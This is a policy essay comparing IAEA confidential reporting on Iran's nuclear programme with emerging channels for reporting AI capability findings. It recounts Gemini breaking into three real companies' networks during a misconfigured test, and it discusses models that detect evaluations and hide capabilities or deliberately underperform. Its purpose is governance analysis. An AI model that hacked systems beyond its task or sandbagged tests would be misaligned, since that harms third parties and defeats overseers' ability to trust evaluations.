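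The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the referral. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they argued that the Statute gave the Board a "mandatory obligation" to report non-compliance, and recounted how the Board had put off that obligation at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026. As with South Korea and Egypt, the Board had decided for itself when to act, despite the word "shall" in the Statute.

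Russia, China and Iran said the referral lacked a legal basis. That is hard to accept, because the Statute provides for referral after a finding of non-compliance. Their complaint that the Board was acting politically has more merit, because the legal duty to refer was as strong in June 2025 as it was 15 months later.

The Security Council was already receiving the Iran reports, so the referral gave it little new information. The referral was also unlikely to lead to action, because Russia and China can veto any resolution. In October Grossi went to the Council and urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

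### The claim that the reports were a pretext

As evidence for this claim, Iran points mainly to the timing of the attacks. Israel attacked the day after the Board's June 2025 resolution, and the second war began the day after the February 2026 report. The United States also co-sponsored the request for the May 2025 assessment and bombed Iran seven months after making it. On 19 November 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

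The Agency says it reports what the Board asks for and opposes attacks on nuclear facilities. On 13 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that such facilities must never be attacked. He cited IAEA General Conference resolutions that treat attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law.

The new report's timing is weak evidence that it caused the second war, since the United States could hardly have prepared for war overnight. Reuters wrote on 27 February that Washington could use the report to support its case against Iran. But Reuters also wrote in the same story that President Donald Trump had already massed forces in the region and threatened military action, and that talks the day before had produced no breakthrough.

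The May 2025 assessment is harder to dismiss, because it was circulated only 13 days before the first attack. Governments certainly used it. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the four Western sponsors told the Board that it "speaks for itself" on Iran's obstruction and concealment, but they were arguing for a resolution, not for bombing. Anyone who cited the assessment as proof that Iran was building a bomb also had to ignore the Agency's statement that it had no credible indications of a current weapons programme.

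The reports gave Iran's opponents arguments that carried the Agency's authority, but the public record does not establish that either attack depended on them. Stricter secrecy would have done little to remove a pretext for war, because a government seeking one could still cite the Board's public resolution.

### The claim that the reports supplied targets

This accusation mostly concerns future attacks. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by the pro-Iranian outlet ABNA24, presents Tehran's argument that the United States has access to inspectors' information and may use it to choose new targets. Iran also says that demands for inspections during the war are an attempt to gather intelligence.

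In November 2026 Iran pointed to new evidence, a recent US military offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wrote to the IAEA about the danger that someone might disclose or exploit what the Agency knows. The Agency promised on 12 November to protect "all confidential information", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The offer does not show that inspectors had given the United States any information. It arguably suggests they had not, because the United States wanted more information than it had.

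There is little evidence for Iran's claim about the attacks so far. Western intelligence services discovered Fordow before Iran declared it to the Agency, so the attackers did not need inspectors to find it. The attackers targeted the tunnels at Isfahan in June 2025, eight months before the Agency confirmed what Iran had stored there (CNA). The Agency did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant, so it could not have provided it.

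The second war does not fit the claim well either. In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA listed attacks on the nuclear sites at Natanz and Bushehr and on the heavy water plant at Khondab, but none on the Isfahan tunnels. If the attackers had used the February report to pick targets, the tunnels would have been the obvious choice. ABNA24 says the attackers hit enrichment facilities at Isfahan in both wars, but it dates the second war to January 2026, so its account needs confirmation.

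Still, an inspection report could help an attacker in less obvious ways. The attackers may already have known about the tunnels, but official confirmation that highly enriched uranium had been there would make them more certain. Inspectors who entered the bombed sites would also learn what had survived.

Iran's concern about the future is therefore reasonable. Since November 2025 the Board has wanted every quarterly report to include the location of Iran's uranium. If inspectors found the stock, the Secretariat would be expected to tell all member states, including the United States and Israel, where it was. The Board might then publish the report within days, as it did in March 2026 during the war. The Agency's promise to protect confidential information would not prevent this.

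One remedy would be to give the Board quantities and enrichment levels but keep exact locations within the Secretariat. The Board would have to change its request, and governments would have to trust inspectors who said they had seen the material but did not say where. Withholding locations would remove one source of information that the IAEA can control, but it would not protect Iran from other countries' spies.

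### The claim that the Agency passed secrets to Israel

Iran published its main documentary evidence on 12 June 2025, the day of the non-compliance finding. Its intelligence ministry said the documents showed that Grossi had been coordinating with Israel since 2016. They reportedly included records of meetings with Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's former representative to the Agency, and a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016 (Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025)).

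In May 2016 Amano was still Director General, and Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna. A meeting between two ambassadors to the same organisation is ordinary diplomacy. Even if the documents are genuine, the published description does not show Grossi giving Israel information from inspections.

The IAEA had not commented when Shafaq News reported the story, and it is unclear whether it ever responded to these documents. In IAEA (2025), the Board commended the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of Grossi and his staff that same day, but several governments that voted for this wording are among those Iran accuses of influencing him. Soldier of the Pen's *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), a blog by a long-standing member of the safeguards department, calls Iran's accusations against the department unjustified, a view that is informed but not independent.

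Iran has continued to make the accusation without publishing better evidence. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, a December 2026 newsletter article, reports the charge that Grossi gave sensitive information about Iranian facilities to the United States and Israel, but cites no document or witness. It also says Iran used declassified American papers to argue that the United States threatened the IAEA's budget after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear installation in 1981. If accurate, that would be evidence that the United States put pressure on the Agency long before Grossi led it, but it would not be evidence of leaks to Israel.

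There is much better evidence that information went from Israel to the Agency. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA has the whole archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018. Iran also objects to the 2025 assessment on the grounds that the Agency used Israeli material. Receiving intelligence from a government hostile to Iran creates a risk of bias, but it is different from giving that government secrets in return.

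The best-documented breach of confidentiality in this period benefited Iran. In its May 2025 report, the Agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential Agency documents, including questions inspectors intended to ask. It warned that this could undermine safeguards in Iran, since officials who know the questions can prepare their answers. Iran dismissed one paragraph of the report, probably the one containing this finding, as "slanderous" and unproven. How Iran obtained the documents is not public.

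Israel could also learn a good deal without secret cooperation, because it is a member of the IAEA and its diplomats can read the restricted Iran reports. Iran has published neither of the two things needed to prove its accusation: evidence that Israel had material the Secretariat did not distribute, such as raw inspection data or plant designs, and evidence of who supplied it.

### What inspectors can no longer verify

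When the first attacks began, the Agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 per cent and 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material and estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. The Agency aims to check highly enriched uranium once a month, but by 13 November 2026 it had not done so in Iran for 17 months.

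The restrictions on access became more severe after the second war.

| Date of report | Access to declared facilities | What the Agency could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2026 | 12 of 22 visited at least once since June 2025 | The status of bombed facilities and the uranium in them |
| 4 June 2026 | Only Bushehr's three units, on 1–3 June | The status of every facility except Bushehr |
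| 1 September 2026 | None since the previous report | The status of bombed facilities and the uranium in them |
| 13 November 2026 | Only Bushehr, on 12–15 September | Whether Iran had diverted declared nuclear material |

Some press coverage exaggerated the loss of access. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reported that Agency staff had visited Iran only once since June 2025, but they carried out ten inspections or design checks at Bushehr and in Tehran in October and November 2025 alone. The September 2026 visit was probably the only one since the previous quarterly report.

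The Agency could not learn from those visits what had happened to the highly enriched uranium, the most important question, because Iran kept it elsewhere. According to Murphy, the Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material remains at one site. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved. Satellite images may support that impression, but they cannot show what is inside a container in a tunnel. Iran has not provided an updated account.

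In the November report, the Agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material. The Agency lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any material. It had warned Iran in January that it would be unable to rule out diversion without access and reports.

The sentence closely resembles the Board's finding of June 2025, but the situation had become much worse. In 2025 the doubt came from old undeclared activities, and inspectors could still measure the uranium Iran had declared. The Secretariat had concluded that this declared uranium remained in peaceful use in 2024. By November 2026 the doubt extended to the declared stock, including the highly enriched uranium. Someone who read only the two sentences could easily miss this change, but the quantities and inspection dates in the full reports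 make it clear.

Some of the loss predated the wars. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that it had already lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, because Iran had removed the Agency's monitoring equipment. Access to the bombed plants would not reveal how many centrifuges Iran had made since the removal or where it had put them. Inspectors would need access to the workshops and their records, and some gaps might be permanent.

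Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually. He told the Board on 18 November that technical steps could let them back in and build confidence for a wider agreement (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). In letters quoted in the November report, Iran said it was committed to resuming full safeguards, but not while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities.

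On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, said that the Agency had no right to demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the strikes (JNS's *Iran*). Grossi had come close to condemning them in his June statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026), where he called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", but he did not name the United States or Israel in that passage. Even if the two sides agree on wording, inspectors will have to compare whatever they find with an estimate from June 2025, without a continuous record of what happened to the uranium in between.

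## Who now receives confidential findings on AI capabilities

The IAEA has to tell its member governments every quarter what it cannot verify, even without access to Iran's highly enriched uranium. No worldwide organisation is known to do this for AI. When a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, the company that built it, or a tester working with that company, is usually the first to find out. A few regulators and government institutes then receive some of these findings, each under its own rules.

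Published legal texts govern two of the channels, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and California's Senate Bill 53. The others depend on voluntary testing, company pledges or diplomacy, and their confidentiality terms are much less clear.

| Channel | Sender and recipient | Non-public content | Public version | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers to the European AI Office | Test results, safeguards, security measures, development plans | A summary by the developer, in some cases | None in the code |
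| California, internal use | Large developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | None | None in the act |
| California, incidents | Developers to the same office | Reports of critical safety incidents | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | None in the act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own testers to the British government and the developer | Results for particular models | Whatever the institute publishes | Unclear |
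| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI; recipients unclear | Presumably test results and internal records | Unclear | Unclear |
| US–China channel | Each government to the other | AI incidents | Unclear | Unclear |

### What the European AI Office receives

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers can sign a voluntary code, finished in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the act. According to the Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

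In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out what these companies agree to send. The main document is a Model Report, due by the time a company puts a model on the market. It includes:

- all test results relevant to the model's most serious risks, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the Office asks;
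- the safeguards, their limitations, and the security measures that protect the model from theft;
- a general description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The samples let officials read some of what the model did, so they do not have to rely on the company's scores alone. Each company also sends the Office its written framework for managing risk within five business days of its approval. In the framework, the company estimates when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. For its most capable models, a company updates the Model Report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

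The Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws require the company to remove something. An American company might therefore have to leave out findings that US law protects, likely including results on nuclear or biological weapons, so the Office could miss some of the most serious findings. Because the report is tied to the model's release, a company can also use a powerful model internally for months before the report is due.

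*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the code's vice-chairs, reproduces the transparency chapter's explanation of Article 78 of the AI Act, which governs secrecy. Recipients must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, especially trade secrets and intellectual property, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. National authorities that receive information through the Office have the same duty. In the IAEA's system, by contrast, Article 5 binds the Agency but not the governments that read its reports.

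Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if they have agreed to protect it. It is unclear whether the Commission has shared any AI findings this way.

A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 only appears to balance secrecy against regulators' needs, and proposes giving regulators access on "confidential but enforceable terms". The criticism probably matters less for companies that have signed the code, because they have already agreed to hand over their results, unless the Office wants something the code does not list.

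The code contains commitments by companies, so it sets no penalty for an official who leaks a Model Report. EU staff have a general duty of professional secrecy and can face disciplinary action for breaking it.

The public receives less. A company publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. It writes the summary itself, can describe the results in general terms, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that meets the code's test for being as safe as an existing reference model. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but outsiders can do so only if the report leaks.

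### What California receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers the period before release, which the European Model Report does not cover. It requires large developers to report on models they use internally. The act applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and counts them as large if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

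These companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

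The Californian office gets much less than the European one. The act does not say what a summary must contain, and does not require the underlying test results or samples of the model's output. Within the office, only staff with a specific need may read the summaries. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries, and the office's yearly report, required from January 2027, covers only incidents. The public may therefore learn nothing from this channel about a model that a company never releases.

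When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This rule is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing. The IAEA gave no such notice in February 2016, when it left most of the uranium figures out of its Iran report.

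Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
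- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as limited to deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. That omits the fourth kind, the only one that does not require actual harm. Even with that kind included, most break-ins by a model would not meet the threshold.

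The state can share incident reports more widely than the internal-use summaries. After weighing the risks to secrets and security, it may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The yearly report will contain only anonymised and combined information, but few companies build models this large. If the report mentions a single incident, readers may guess, rightly or wrongly, which company was involved.

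Under the act, a large developer that fails to send a required document or report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the act sets no penalty for an official who discloses such a document or report. It also protects employees working on these risks who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, a list that does not include journalists.

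Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the state's emergency office still had no official reporting system after the act took effect and offered only interim contact details.

California has since begun to add outside checks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The laws create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, but do not require companies to be audited. Nine days later Newsom ordered faster implementation and asked for recommendations on stronger rules.

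The recommendations came out on 18 November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that they include mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and reporting of more kinds of incident. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) presents them as an attempt to fill a gap in federal oversight. The legislature would have to turn most of them into law. If it did, the state could receive findings from independent testers as well as companies' own summaries.

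### Government testers, embedded evaluators and the US–China channel

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produces its own capability findings by testing models, often before their release. Companies give it access voluntarily. The AI Office and California, by contrast, mostly receive findings from developers.

The institute has published results on named models, including a joint evaluation with its American counterpart, released in November 2024, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The two governments presumably shared unpublished results while preparing it, and readers cannot tell what the testers left out. Such cooperation shows that governments can exchange findings on a named model without an international agency.

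Institutes in several countries also belong to an international network. The EU code (Samwald et al.) asks companies to take account of relevant information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose. That provision does not oblige the institutes to share confidential results with one another or with the Office, and it is unclear whether they do so regularly.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see unreleased models and perhaps the internal debate about them, which a government tester may never see. Their usefulness to anyone else depends on terms that are still unclear, most importantly whether they may report to a government or publish over the company's objection. California may move in the same direction, since Newsom's order contemplated placing state-approved verifiers inside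 the leading companies.

A company that has signed the EU code includes available reports by outside evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality duties allow and as long as the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. It can also have the evaluators send certain information directly to the AI Office, in which case the company cannot edit that information first. Neither arrangement guarantees that the findings will be published.

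In the same month, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. A warning about an incident covers less than a capability finding, because one government could tell the other that a model had attacked a network without saying how well it performed in tests or what else it could do. It is also unclear what counts as an incident, whether either side must report one, and whether they have used the channel.

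Better access may not be enough, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of overseeing AI. A regulator could then have every test result and still not know what the model would do outside the test. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgements, and he presents the patterns he finds as hypotheses. His warning about tests is harder to dismiss, because the European and British channels rely heavily on test results.

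### How the Gemini breaches became public

In May 2026 Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, tested the hacking abilities of Google's Gemini model by telling it to retrieve information from a simulated organisation. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that, through setup errors, the simulated organisation had the same name as a real company and the test system, which should have been isolated, was connected to the internet.

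Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's network. In two further tests, it found login details in public online repositories and used them to enter the systems of two other companies. Google said that the model stopped once it recognised the companies were real, and that it did no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information.

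*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breaches to the testing partner's misconfiguration. The misconfiguration explains why Gemini could reach real companies, but the breaches were also a capability finding, because the model found exposed passwords by itself and used them to break into working corporate networks.

Word of the breaches spread slowly. Irregular said it had notified "all relevant labs" in late July, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. By then the press had reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That news may have led Irregular to re-examine its own tests, but the firm may also have known about the breaches in those tests since May.

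Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, but it is unclear when. It decided against a public announcement because no damage had occurred, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the organisation concerned. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not invited Gemini to do so.

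Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The confirmation came about four months after the tests and seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Google and Irregular still did not name the companies or the version of Gemini.

California's law probably did not require Google to report the breaches. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Gemini deceived Google. In an order issued the day Google confirmed the breaches, Newsom asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the other recent hackings by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

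The European position is less certain. Google has signed the EU code, which commits companies to reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that their model was involved. Google could argue that a breach without damage was not serious. But even a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened, can oblige a company to update its Model Report within a reasonable time. Whether Google had to do so here depends partly on which version of Gemini Irregular tested. It is unclear whether Google told the AI Office anything. If it did, Article 78 would have discouraged the Office from saying so.

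The Hindustan Times also reports that Irregular was involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed. Irregular, a private contractor, may therefore have known more for a time about breaches across the industry than any regulator did. Its clients compete with one another, and no known public rule required it to combine what it had learned and warn a government.

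Readers had only a newspaper's account and Google's comments to go on, whereas the leaks of IAEA reports on Iran had given the public official documents to read. Later coverage introduced mistakes. The Hindustan Times headline called the victims "AI companies", although nobody had identified them. Complex wrote that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Irregular, which is probably wrong, since Kerns describes Irregular as a third party. Ownership matters because, under the EU code, a tester does not count as independent if the developer controls it.

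Google also lost the chance to give the first account. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents, so Google could have published a short report in August without naming the affected companies. It could have explained which safeguards failed and whether the same version of Gemini was available to customers.

### Why there is no IAEA for AI yet

No worldwide body is known to receive confidential findings on named AI models from several countries. The EU's AI Office comes closest. It acts for 27 countries, and both American and European companies have signed its code of practice. But the reports it receives come from companies rather than governments, and the United States and China have no right to read them.

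The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. It is written by scientists from many countries and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the EU code's safety chapter. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The scientists write for publication and draw mainly on public research, so governments do not receive a fuller, restricted version like the one they receive of the IAEA's implementation report. If a company or government institute keeps a dangerous result to itself, the scientists may not know it exists.

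The best-known proposal for an international agency came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short text from May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how they deployed their models. They did not explain who would read the inspectors' findings or how much the public would learn.

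That year, Robert Trager and colleagues instead proposed, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an organisation that would certify countries based on how well each regulated its own developers. It would mainly need evidence about national regulators, so most test results could presumably stay within each country. The drawback is that other governments would have to trust the regulator's account of what a model could do.

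Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, deals more directly with secrecy. He considers how inspectors could use mechanisms built into specialised chips to check compliance with rules on training large models. He expects chip users to object that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs, so he proposes developing inspection methods that protect this information, before any treaty depends on them. States might still have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all of them already disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are.

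One of Baker's example rules would require developers to stop training a model if its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. To enforce that rule, other governments might only need to know whether the model had reached that level, and the inspectors could keep the detailed results confidential. But governments would have to trust the test, and a model that detected that it was being tested could deliberately score below the limit.

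Baker's study also predates the incidents of 2026, and he noted that governments then gave AI security a fairly low priority. He therefore recommended starting with a limited inspection system that governments can strengthen quickly when they become more willing. International nuclear inspections grew in the same way, from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

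## What would carry over from nuclear to AI capability reporting

The case for two-tier reporting rests on three premises:

1. Parties disclose more when the details stay confidential.
2. A public summary gives outsiders enough assurance.
3. Leaks do not destroy the first two benefits.

If all three premises hold, governments learn more than they would under full publication and the public loses little. The nuclear cases partly support the first, mostly contradict the second, and support the third only for finished reports.

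### Whether confidentiality brings more disclosure

The best evidence for the first premise is the 1997 bargain, in which states accepted wider inspections in return for stricter secrecy rules. Article 7 of the protocol, quoted in a letter from Iran that the IAEA circulated in 2021, also lets a state ask for "managed access". The state and the IAEA then arrange the visit so that inspectors can do their work without spreading commercial secrets or information useful for making weapons.

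But states have also disclosed a great deal to the rivals they had most reason to fear. Baker notes that some arms treaties required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other the number, types and locations of all the weapons the treaties limited. The two also shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Each got the same facts in return, so reciprocity may explain this openness better than confidentiality does. Baker lists the protection of state and commercial secrets as one of eleven pressures on negotiators, alongside cost, sovereignty and fear of biased inspectors.

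Confidentiality did much less to get states to disclose embarrassing facts. The IAEA had promised secrecy to both South Korea and Egypt, but South Korea gave false accounts for years, and Egypt handed over undeclared material only after IAEA staff had noticed its scientists' publications.

In its February 2021 letter, Iran called leaks "a critical challenge" to its cooperation with the Agency. Iran stopped applying its additional protocol that month, but probably more because of the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal than because of leaks, since inspectors had kept working in Iran through more than 16 years of leaks. Nobody can properly test whether secrecy helps the Agency get access, because every state with a comprehensive agreement has the same promise of secrecy.

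It seems that confidentiality helps parties accept intrusive inspection but rarely persuades them to confess. Promising it would probably help an AI regulator see unreleased models. To learn about bad results, the regulator would also need its own testers or penalties for concealment.

### Whether the public summary is enough

The Safeguards Statement gave the same standard conclusion for Syria as for Barbados, and did not mention that three states had kept inspectors out of parts of their plants. In 2016 the Iran reports stated only that the uranium stock had stayed under the limit, without giving a figure. These summaries reassured only readers who already trusted the Secretariat. Summaries worked better when they included something readers could check, such as the lists naming individual states or the later figure for Iran's stock.

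A good track record can make up for some missing detail. Baker examined three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest verification system for each kind had no known major failure and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. However, that record excludes any violations that were never discovered, and the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. AI testers have no comparable record, so an assurance from them without supporting detail deserves less trust than one from the IAEA.

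### Whether leaks undo the benefits

The Director General kept reporting on Iran every quarter even though the press often obtained the reports within a day. Some leaks gave the public detail that the summaries lacked. This supports the third premise as it applies to finished reports that the Secretariat wrote for governments.

It does not extend to working files. The 2009 draft on weapons work reached the public without its main caveat, and the early news of enriched particles at Natanz misled readers for about two years. Iran also obtained questions that inspectors intended to ask. Similarly, an AI developer that obtained hidden test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to fail the ones about dangerous skills. The test would then lose its value even if the public never heard of the leak.

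### What is different about a capability finding

An inspector can weigh a batch of uranium with a known margin of error, and a second inspector can weigh it again. A capability finding, by contrast, depends on the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use, whether its safeguards are on, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one who allows 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Both reports would be accurate, so readers learn very little from a summary that omits the number of attempts.

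A finding that a model lacks a capability is especially hard to interpret. It resembles the IAEA's conclusion that a state has no undeclared material, which inspectors cannot reach by weighing material. A model that recognises a test can also hide what it can do, and Rost argues that even full access to the model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

He contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company that sells COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, but the program is a simple statistical model that predicts no better than untrained volunteers. Any reviewer with access and statistical training could assess it. Two-tier reporting suits that kind of secrecy because somebody knows the answer and only has to decide who else may read it. If a model conceals an ability from everyone, the confidential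 report will be as wrong as the public summary.

The second difference is that AI findings mostly concern companies. A government can compel a company in its territory to submit to tests, whereas the IAEA has to negotiate with sovereign states. But companies have competitors, some in the countries that would receive the findings. A developer might reasonably fear that a foreign government would pass its methods to a rival.

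American regulation of medical devices suggests that officials can publish findings about named companies even in a field full of trade secrets. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews manufacturers' evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a public database of reported harms. It can also order recalls. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. But 76 per cent of those devices were for radiology, most did one narrow task and none used generative AI, so a general-purpose model is much harder to assess.

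Models also change faster than nuclear stocks. The IAEA's most frequent routine checks on weapons material are monthly, and its reports on Iran are quarterly. A developer can retrain a model within weeks or give it new tools in a day. Each finding therefore needs to include the exact model version, its settings and the test date. The FDA uses Predetermined Change Control Plans for devices that change after they go on sale. An AI developer could also agree in advance which changes require a new test, and report any such change at once.

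### Four kinds of leaked detail

Leaked information about a model can do quite different kinds of harm.

| Leaked detail | Main harm | Closest nuclear example | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test score | Embarrassment or misreading | The size of Iran's uranium stock | Usually until the next model |
| A trade secret | Rivals copy a method | The design of a fuel plant | Until the method is obsolete |
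| A security weakness | Attackers use it | The location of uranium at Isfahan | Until the developer repairs it |
| Usable know-how | Someone builds a weapon | A working warhead design | Indefinitely |

Most of the leaked Iran reports contained the first kind of detail, along with some of the third. Two decades of leaks without a collapse in reporting are therefore weak evidence about the last row. The IAEA could publish the weight of Iran's uranium without helping anyone enrich it, but a model's answer to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous may itself be dangerous to publish.

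A single test transcript can show that the model succeeded, how the company prompted it, which trick got past the safeguards, and what instructions the model then produced. The test samples that developers send the European AI Office under the EU code may already include such text.

### Fewer recipients

The difference in numbers alone seems to support Iran's proposal to send the reports on its programme only to the Board's 35 members, instead of to GovAtom's 1,000 or more users.

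Suppose each reader of a report independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of readers.

| Readers | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 175 (five in each of 35 delegations) | 84% | 16% |
| 35 | 97% | About 3% |

The middle row represents Iran's proposal more fairly, because more than 35 people would read a report sent to 35 governments. The risk of a leak also accumulates over successive reports. With 35 readers and four reports a year, the chance that at least one report leaks within 20 years is about 94 per cent.

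The assumption that readers leak independently is unrealistic. Members of a delegation follow the same instructions, and a report that gives one government a reason to leak may give its allies the same reason. Most readers would probably never leak anything, while a few might do so often. Suppose that one reader has a 50 per cent chance of leaking and everyone else still has a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of a leak is then 82 per cent with 1,000 readers. With 35 readers, it is 52 per cent if the likely leaker is among them and about 3 per cent if not. Which readers lose access can therefore matter more than how many do. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which may be stronger in a small group because a leaker is easier to identify.

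Small groups have a mixed record of keeping secrets in the nuclear cases. The 2009 draft leaked although it was meant only for ElBaradei and his closest colleagues. The terms for Parchin, known to Iran, the Agency and the six powers it had briefed, reached the press in five weeks. The parties to the 2015 deal did better, keeping the details of their decisions on Iran's uranium out of the press for more than seven months.

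Narrow distribution also leaves some governments less informed than others. The shorter Iran reports of 2016 probably had the same effect, putting governments without their own intelligence at a disadvantage. If only a few governments received AI capability reports, they would probably be the ones that host the leading developers. The rest would have to defend their networks and hospitals without knowing which AI abilities to prepare for.

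Slow delivery can also be a problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has traditionally exchanged classified information with its members by diplomatic pouch. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), this can cause delays and may keep members from meeting their obligations on time. An AI finding that is out of date within weeks needs a secure electronic channel from the start.

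### Reports that can survive a leak, and a separate annex

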